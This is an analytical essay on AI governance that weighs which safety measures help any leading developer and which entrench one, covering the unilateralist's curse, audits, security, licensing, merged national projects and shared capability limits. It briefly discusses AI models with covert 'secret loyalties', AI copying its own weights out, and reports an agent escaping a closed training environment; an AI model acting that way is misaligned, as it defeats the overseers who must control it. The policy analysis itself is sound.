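Suppose that a push would gain 0.06 if A stays trustworthy and lose 0.08 if A changes for the worse, and that A has a 60 percent chance of staying trustworthy. Pushing now has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.06 − 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.004. Now suppose a backer waits a year, learns whether A is still trustworthy, and pushes only if it is. Even if a late push has half the effect, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018, more than four times as much. If what the backer learns is wrong a quarter of the time, the expected value of waiting falls to 0.0095, which is still more than that of pushing now.

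With perfect information, waiting is the better choice here unless a late push has less than a ninth of the effect of an early one. That could happen. The people who started the atomic bomb project and OpenAI had most of their influence early on. If AI is about to take over most AI research, a year may also be most of the time left.

Waiting is also useless if the evidence comes too late to act on, as it would if the question were whether A will stop once it has a decisive lead. Smaller tests come sooner. One is whether the companies that said in September 2026 that they would like to slow down actually do so. Another is whether a trust that can appoint a company's directors will defy the shareholders, which it might have to do. A backer who expects such a test within months has a good reason to hold off, or to give support in instalments that the backer can stop.

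This favours reversible strategies, such as a grant that can end after a year. A merger of five companies is hard to undo once their staff and chips are in one place, so it needs a stronger case than its expected value at the time of the decision would suggest.

### The most optimistic person acts

All of this assumes one backer making one decision, but many people could start an AI company or a campaign, and each judges alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why that is dangerous even if they all mean well.

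In the paper's model, *N* people each estimate the value of a project with some random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If the project is actually harmful, the chance that at least one person mistakes it for a good one grows with *N*, just as the chance of a fatal mistake grows with the number of developers. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that someone goes ahead is 16 percent with one person, about 50 percent with four, and 82 percent with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the person who overestimates the project most determines whether it goes ahead.

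Auctions have the same problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

A sensible bidder therefore bids below their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the equivalent adjustment for projects. If good and bad projects are equally common and the errors in people's estimates are as large as the real differences between projects, two people should each act only when their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only when it is above 1. Someone considering a project can apply this by imagining that everyone else who could have started it looked at it and declined, and asking whether it still seems like a good idea.

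Their examples include Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left the Manhattan Project. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British atomic programme. Other physicists had probably made the same discovery and kept quiet.

The model doesn't exactly apply to somebody who founds a careful AI company, because it assumes that a project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out, and founders of careful companies believe the opposite. But I think the same problem arises when each founder estimates how much safer their own company would be than the others, because the people who go ahead will tend to be those who overestimate it most. Would-be founders read the same essays and know the same people, so their errors are probably similar. This weakens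 the curse, but it also means that asking each other for advice won't correct the errors they share.

The best objection comes from the paper itself, in which Bostrom and colleagues admit it isn't clear that more conformity would have helped in the past, since much progress came from people whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this, arguing that there may be too little lone action in the world rather than too much, because people who act alone already face ridicule, lawsuits, lost jobs and worse. Its examples include Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman.

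That is a good defence of an employee who warns the public about a dangerous model, but a poor one of starting another frontier company, where the usual penalties hardly apply. Investors have offered founders billions of dollars to go ahead, and rewards that large add to the curse's bias toward action.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, from sharing information to accepting a majority vote. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could agree on guidelines. But the curse also works in reverse when any one participant can spoil a plan. If five companies must all stop for a pause to work, the one least in favor of pausing decides for the other four. Bostrom and colleagues also think there may be a case for excluding a country from a joint decision if it wants a vote but intends to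 go ahead whatever the result. That might be fair in a decision about AI, but it wouldn't stop the country from going ahead.

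## Which safety measures help any leader, and which lock one in

People who can't control who leads in AI can still choose which safety measures to support. A *leader-neutral measure* improves the outcome whichever actor is ahead. A reliable test for whether an AI is lying would probably be one. A *leader-entrenching measure* makes whoever is ahead harder to overtake, check or replace. A law giving one company all the best chips would do this. Some measures do both, and those are the hardest to judge.

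### The leader-swap test

To find out what a safety measure does, an analyst can keep it fixed and imagine each possible leader in front: a careful company, a careless one, a government that answers to voters, one that no longer does, and a rival state. For each leader, the analyst compares the world with the measure to the world without it. A measure helps under a terrible leader if it makes things less bad than they would otherwise be, even if the leader stays terrible. The analyst then asks whether the measure makes each leader harder to check or replace.

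The test applies to the measure as that leader would run it. An inspection agency looks useful under anyone if its inspectors stay honest, but a president who wanted to be a dictator would appoint friends to run it. The agency might still pass the test if Congress and the courts chose the inspectors instead of the president.

The test is useful because people tend to judge a proposal by imagining their own side in charge. An official who wants the power to stop any company's training run should also imagine the next president using it against every company but one.

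### Alignment research can help a tyrant

Published alignment research looks like a clear case of a safety measure that helps any leader. If a company works out how to stop AI from pursuing goals of its own and publishes the method, even a careless rival can read the paper and use it.

But alignment often means making AI do what its developer wants, and some developers may want terrible things. In *Misalignment or Misuse? The AGI Alignment Tradeoff* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, but that aligned AGI could too, because people could misuse it. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger of misuse.

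Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0 and a good leader's safe success is worth 1. A bad leader has a 30 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and published alignment research would cut that to 10 percent. If the bad leader's rule is worth *v*, the research changes the expected value from 0.7*v* to 0.9*v*, a change of 0.2*v*. That is a gain of 0.08 when *v* is 0.4 and a loss of 0.2 when *v* is −1. The disagreement is therefore about whether living under the bad leader would be better than the catastrophe, and alignment research passes the test under that leader only if you think it would.

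Someone who thinks a dictator's rule would be worse than extinction might still want to publish safety research, because a good leader might use it. If the research helped good and bad leaders equally, they should publish when a good leader is more likely than not. But a careful leader would probably have done much of the work anyway. If publication cut a good leader's risk by 5 percentage points and a bad leader's by 20, they should publish only when the chance of a good leader is above 80 percent.

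These numbers are based on the assumption that the bad leader will build the AI either way. A ruler who knows that nobody can control a superintelligence has a selfish reason not to build one, and alignment research removes that reason. But this matters only for rulers who believe in the danger, and careless leaders usually don't.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches to alignment needn't, in principle, increase misuse. Researchers could try to build AI that obeys both the law and its owner, and refuses to help with a coup. But a leader who controls the training can train the refusals out, so the method protects people only if somebody else can check what the leader has trained. That is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want good governance, along with AI that resists manipulation and ways to contain AI if alignment fails.

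Published research may also help less than people expect, whoever leads. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that researchers developed most safety methods for a single powerful AI. AGI might instead emerge from many weaker agents that divide up the work and can do things together that none can do alone. A developer could then align each agent and still lose control of the group.

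### Checks that somebody else can run

An AI has a *secret loyalty* if it covertly serves one person or group while appearing to work for everyone. For example, an engineer might train a military AI to follow the chief executive's orders during a coup. Forethought expects such loyalties to be easier to hide in a single merged project.

Almost any leader would want a way to find secret loyalties in AI models. A careful company wants to know whether an employee has tampered with its model, and a dictator wants to know whether the army's AI is loyal to a general. The dictator could also use the method to find and remove an AI's loyalty to the constitution. The check mostly helps the leader keep control if only the leader can run it, but the leader finds it harder to hide anything if several independent groups, such as courts, legislators and competing laboratories, can run it too.

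The same is true of outside audits in general. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who would check these figures and report incidents.

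A careless company can refuse the voluntary audits that a careful one would invite. If the careless company then takes the lead, audits of the leader stop when they are most needed. Voluntary audits therefore fail the leader-swap test. A legal requirement could pass it, as long as the leader doesn't control the auditors or the courts.

Auditors must also be able to tell the public what they found. When METR examined Anthropic's research this autumn, the company cut most of the best evidence from the published report. But METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers couldn't check the reasoning, but they knew how much they were taking on trust. A leader with something to hide would insist on a contract that didn't let auditors disclose this.

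Audits can also reveal secrets that help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for the cuts. The harm is greatest when the leader is careful and its rivals aren't. An auditor could reduce it by giving the details to a government or a court and publishing only the conclusions, but then everyone else has to trust that government or court.

Whistleblowers can reveal things a leader never shows an auditor. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes protecting employees who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. A rule in American defence law requires a "substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to show before anything has gone wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a channel for dissent in which a representative argues the employee's case, so the employee can stay anonymous, and someone must resolve the complaint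 rather than just file it.

Such warnings need to move quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse would model the channel on CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Fast warnings help any leader who wants to hear them. But an employee who discovers that the leader is planning a coup needs to be able to tell someone else, so the channel should also reach people outside the leader's control.

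### Security protects whoever has the model

Security against ordinary thieves helps under almost every leader, even a bad one, because criminals who stole a model that can design a biological weapon would add to whatever danger the leader poses. Precautions that stop an AI from copying its own weights to outside computers are useful under any leader for similar reasons.

Whether security against other governments helps depends on who leads. It keeps a careless rival from quickly catching up with a careful leader by stealing the model. But it also protects a tyrant's lead, and stealing the tyrant's model might be the only way to restore a balance.

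Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, identify a related problem with plans that rely on threatened sabotage. Each country needs enough security to keep terrorists from stealing its models, but not so much that rivals can't see what it is doing or interfere with it. If one country made its projects impossible to watch or damage, the others could no longer deter it. They might even attack as its security improved, while an attack could still work.

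Nobody knows how to keep security at that middle level on purpose. It would be odd to build a defence that stops a skilled criminal gang but lets a foreign intelligence agency through, and criminals often get hold of governments' tools. It makes more sense to protect the weights as well as possible and to be open about what the model can do and who may use it. Outsiders can know that the leader has a model capable of running a coup without having a copy of the weights.

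Too much security is also easier to correct than too little, provided the company still obeys a government. The government can later order the company to share a model that it kept too secret, but nobody can get back weights that thieves have copied. This is a stronger reason for strict security now, while every leading developer is still subject to some government, than it would be after one of them had gained a decisive advantage.

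### Giving everyone else good AI

A leader is harder to resist if no one else has advanced AI. Journalists, courts, opposition parties and smaller countries could use good models to spot fraud, defend their computers and understand what the leader is doing. A monopoly would have little reason to sell them such models, so a law might have to require it to offer near-frontier models at a low price.

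But anyone who can use a model to defend a hospital may also be able to use it to attack one. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* says that no single actor or small group should be able to dominate the rest, but also that a world where any malicious individual can easily harm millions does not have the right balance of power. Barnett and Scher doubt that better defences would solve this, because some weapons, such as biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against.

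A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can watch for misuse and shut out a terrorist, but it can also shut out a newspaper on the morning of a coup. If it sells the weights instead, customers can keep using the model whatever the developer does, but nobody can take the weights back from a customer who turns out to be dangerous. Online access is therefore safer under a good leader but protects less well than weights against a bad one.

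Selling only older weights is a compromise. If a leader has to sell each model's weights after twelve months, buyers can always run year-old models, and everyone has had a year to find out what those models can do and prepare for it. But a fixed delay becomes a weaker check on the leader when progress speeds up. If the frontier starts moving twice as fast, a year-old model will soon be as far behind as a two-year-old model used to be. The models for sale also keep getting more dangerous, so a delay that is safe this year may not be safe next year.

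A law could therefore base the delay on what a model can do. A model that can't help with weapons of mass destruction could go on sale early, while a model that can help with them would stay available only online, with monitoring, to customers such as hospitals and allied governments. Several organisations that the leader can't cut off at will could each hold a copy. This wouldn't help under every leader, since a careless one might sell a dangerous model by mistake. But it is hard to think of another measure that would leave people able to resist a leader who had stopped obeying the law.

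### Chips, licences and treaties

Export controls fail the leader-swap test almost by definition, because they are designed to keep a particular country behind. They help if the United States is the better leader, but hurt if it becomes the worse one, and they also make an American leader harder to overtake. A government can lift the controls, but that won't undo the distrust they caused or remove the Chinese chip factories they encouraged. Anyone who supports export controls is therefore betting that the United States will remain the better leader, and has to defend that bet.

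A licensing system for training powerful models formally holds every developer to the same conditions, so a regulator could stop a careless leader and let a careful one continue. But the regulator could also favour its friends when granting licences, and established companies can afford lawyers and safety teams that a newcomer can't. A corrupt government could use an existing licensing system to shut down every competitor but one.

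Regulators also have to decide who needs a licence, and the usual test, the amount of computing used in training, no longer works very well. Under Joe Biden's executive order of 2023, developers had to notify the government before training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most of the Claude models released this year, including ones that advanced the frontier, used less than that, often far less, in a single training run. A licensing rule with Biden's threshold would have missed some of the most capable models.

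Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many governments were writing rules that assumed better AI would come from bigger initial training runs. Companies were already finding other ways to improve it, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A government could lower the threshold, but that would bring more small developers under the rules and protect the big ones from competition. It could instead use *effective compute*, which also counts improvements in algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the major companies' own safety policies already called for new tests whenever effective compute grew by a set factor: two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. However, outsiders can count chips much more easily than they can measure improvements in algorithms.

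An international agreement to stop dangerous AI development would need inspectors, records of where the chips are, and a legal way to shut down a project. Barnett and Scher, who work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call all this an "Off Switch". They want to use it for a long worldwide halt, but they argue that even people who don't expect to need a halt should want to be able to call one. They rate the dangers of four possible futures:

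| Future | Losing control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgement of two people who already favour a halt, but even they see a medium danger of a lasting bad regime in the future they prefer. Whoever controls an organisation that can stop any AI project on Earth could use it to stop everyone else's projects.

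Whether verification equipment could lock in a leader depends on what it can do. Inspectors might put a device in a data centre that reports how many chips are running and on what kind of work. That helps enforce an agreement whoever leads, and it makes a cheating leader easier to catch. A chip that its maker's government can switch off from abroad would also enforce an agreement, but it would let that government shut down its rivals' computing. Verification most clearly avoids this risk when it gives every party the same information and no party control over the others' machines.

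### A merged project and its safeguards

Merging American AI companies into a national project would make the leader much harder to replace, since its closest competitors would disappear. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes seven safeguards to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it should happen.

One is a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or block new training runs. The board would also decide when to let an AI system do more without human permission. Another is a set of rules for pausing. Either the leadership or the technical staff could call an emergency stop, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before moving to each new stage. The remaining five cover urgent warnings and dissent, internal audits, planning for foreign threats, technology for verifying treaties, and limits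 on how much research AI may do by itself.

Safeguards help a lot under a careful president, because even careful people miss things. They may help more under a careless one, since staff who saw a danger could stop the work. A president who wanted to seize power would try to get round them, so how well they work then depends on what the board controls. The president can ignore a board that can only write a letter of protest. But if nobody can start a training run without a code that the board holds, the president has to persuade the board, replace its members or openly break the law, all of which take time and attract attention.

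So people who oppose a merger can still work on the safeguards. The risk is that good safeguards will win support for a bad idea. A senator who would have voted against a national project might vote for one with an expert board, and a later administration could then weaken the board. That administration could remove the safeguards in an afternoon, but turning one project back into five companies would take years.

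### Would shared limits freeze the present order?

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to go past a certain level of capability until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

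OpenAI says the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company halted work on its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a closed training environment. OpenAI says it did so "at a real competitive cost". But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

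Many people worry that such limits would keep today's leaders in front. Whether they would depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a leader's ability is at 100, its rival's is at 93, and both gain one point a month, so the leader is seven months ahead:

- Under a ceiling of 103, the leader stops after three months and the rival arrives seven months later. If the ceiling is still there after a year, the two are level.
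- If both have to slow to half a point a month, the gap stays at seven points, but the rival now needs fourteen months to close it.
- If both have to wait two months before using a new model to build the next one, as Amodei has proposed, the order doesn't change.

Altman and Brockman propose ceilings, so on this simple model their plan would bring the leading companies closer together. That makes it less self-serving than critics of pacing might expect, although a company that had fallen behind would have a selfish reason to support it, and OpenAI was second to Anthropic on the main indexes in November.

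However, the leader could keep buying chips, hiring researchers and discovering better methods while at the ceiling, then jump ahead as soon as the ceiling rose. Zach Stein-Perlman makes this objection in a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, and adds that the pause would probably end suddenly if China stole the accumulated methods. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power, or make companies wait before they deploy new models.

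Choosing what to measure can also favour one company over another. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, where lower is better. Pachocki expects major new abilities when the logarithm of this score reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. But that logarithm is the average error per token, and developers differ in how they cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,050. If one developer cuts the passage into 1,400 tokens and the other into 1,750, the logarithms are 0.75 and 0.60. With a limit at 0.70, the first company could carry on, but the second would already have passed the limit.

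Davidmanheim says a simple limit would hit Anthropic sooner than OpenAI because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. OpenAI employees replied that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that the difference was easy to correct. They are right that it is easy, since one can divide the error by the number of characters instead of tokens. But Davidmanheim objects that a company proposing a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule is unfair.

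Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own scores since its first Claude model and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan agrees that nobody should let AI improve itself without human oversight, but objects to using perplexity as the limit. Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that such a limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to solve problems, write code and behave well.

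That last objection bears on who would lead, because if companies can no longer improve the first stage, whoever is best at the later one will pull ahead while formally obeying the rule. A cap on computing power would likewise favour companies that do more with less, and McCandlish's figures suggest that Anthropic is one of them. A cap on each model's ability would favour companies that are good at making many models work together. Every proposed measure would favour some company, so people should ask who would gain from it before they accept it as purely technical.

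The published charts also show that the companies are starting from models they haven't released. Anthropic's chart includes three, from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's measure of overall ability. OpenAI's chart also ends with an unreleased November model. If the companies set the first ceiling just above these models, neither would have to give up anything it already has, while everyone else would have to pass the safety tests to reach the level the two leaders are already at.

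Limits are more likely to lock in the current order through control of the rules. The ceiling helps followers, but somebody has to define the milestones, approve the safeguards and decide when the limit may rise. If OpenAI and Anthropic do that together, they could write requirements that suit their own methods and that a new company would struggle to meet. Karpf asked of Amodei's plan whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and the question applies equally to Altman's. OpenAI says that competition helps prevent concentrated power, but rules written only by the competitors could weaken that protection.

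An enforced ceiling does well on the leader-swap test. It would restrain a careful company, a careless one or a government project without making any of them harder to overtake, provided it covered all of them. A voluntary ceiling does badly, because a careless leader would ignore it while careful followers obeyed. A ceiling that bound only American companies would let Chinese developers catch up and then overtake them, unless the Chinese developers also agreed to stop or could advance only by copying the American companies.

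### The measures side by side

| Measure | Does it help whoever leads? | Does it lock the leader in? | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | Usually, unless you think a tyrant with obedient AI is worse than a catastrophe | Somewhat, because obedient AI can replace people who might refuse orders | AI that also obeys the law, and outside checks on its training |
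| Checks for secret loyalties | Yes, if outsiders can run them | No | Access for several independent groups |
| Audits and whistleblower protection | Yes, if compulsory | No | The right to report what the leader has withheld |
| Security against criminals | Yes | Hardly | Openness about what the model can do |
| Security against other states | It depends on the leader | Yes | Strong outside audits |
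| Cheap online access | Mostly | No, but the leader can cut it off | Several competing sellers |
| Sale of older weights | It depends on what the model can do | No | Delays that depend on dangerous abilities |
| Export controls | No, they favour one country | Yes | Regular reviews |
| Licensing | It depends on the regulator | Somewhat | Independent regulators and appeals |
| Merged national project | It depends on the leader | Yes | Competitors that stay outside it |
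| Safeguards for a merged project | Yes | No | Physical control over training runs |
| Verification of agreements | Yes | Only if one party can switch off the others' chips | Equal access to the information |
| Shared capability limits | Yes, if somebody enforces them | Mainly against newcomers | Rules that the leaders don't write alone |

### When locking a leader in is worth it

The measures that do best in the table mostly produce information. An audit can reveal that a leader is about to train something dangerous, and a whistleblower can tell the newspapers, but neither can make the leader stop. Somebody needs the power to do that, and whoever has it will be hard to check. Neutral measures are a good place to start but probably not enough, at least if you think a leader might ignore a warning.

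Suppose a safety measure makes a catastrophe less likely, a benefit worth 0.04 whoever leads, but also cuts the chance of replacing a bad leader from 50 percent to 30. If there is a 30 percent chance that the leader is bad, and replacing a bad leader with a good one is worth 0.6, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the measure is just worth having. If the chance of a bad leader is 40 percent, the expected loss rises to 0.048, which is more than the benefit.

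This leaves out the benefit of locking in a good leader. If the measure cuts the chance that a bad actor displaces a good leader from 20 percent to 10, it gains another 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.042, which outweighs the harm in the first example. The value of a measure therefore depends heavily on how leaders lose their place. When voters remove leaders for breaking the law, the change improves things on average, and a measure that obstructs it does a lot of harm. But if leaders fall behind because careless rivals move faster, replacing them makes things worse, and protecting whoever is in front is easier to justify. The same government could reasonably protect a careful company from reckless competitors while refusing to protect itself from elections.

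An expiry date can greatly reduce the risk that a safety measure keeps a bad leader in power. Suppose a bad leader has a 20 percent chance of losing power each year, and a measure reduces that to 10 percent. The chance that the leader is still in power after ten years is 11 percent without the measure, 35 percent if the measure is permanent, and 14 percent if it ends after two years. If the world most needs the measure during those two years, the temporary version provides most of the benefit while adding much less risk.

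But governments often renew temporary powers. Congress gave many of the surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act of 2001 an expiry date, but made most of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date works better if the power ends automatically unless someone outside the leader's control votes to keep it. If a leader borrows chips, a licence that stops working on a set date is a better guarantee than a promise to return them. A leader who becomes powerful enough can ignore any expiry date, so temporary measures are safest well before anyone has a decisive advantage.

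Legislators who think they may someday need to lock in a leader should pass the checks on that leader first. If Congress creates a strong board and protects whistleblowers while there are still several companies, a later merger has to take place under those rules. If it waits until after the merger, it will be asking the most powerful project in the world to accept limits.
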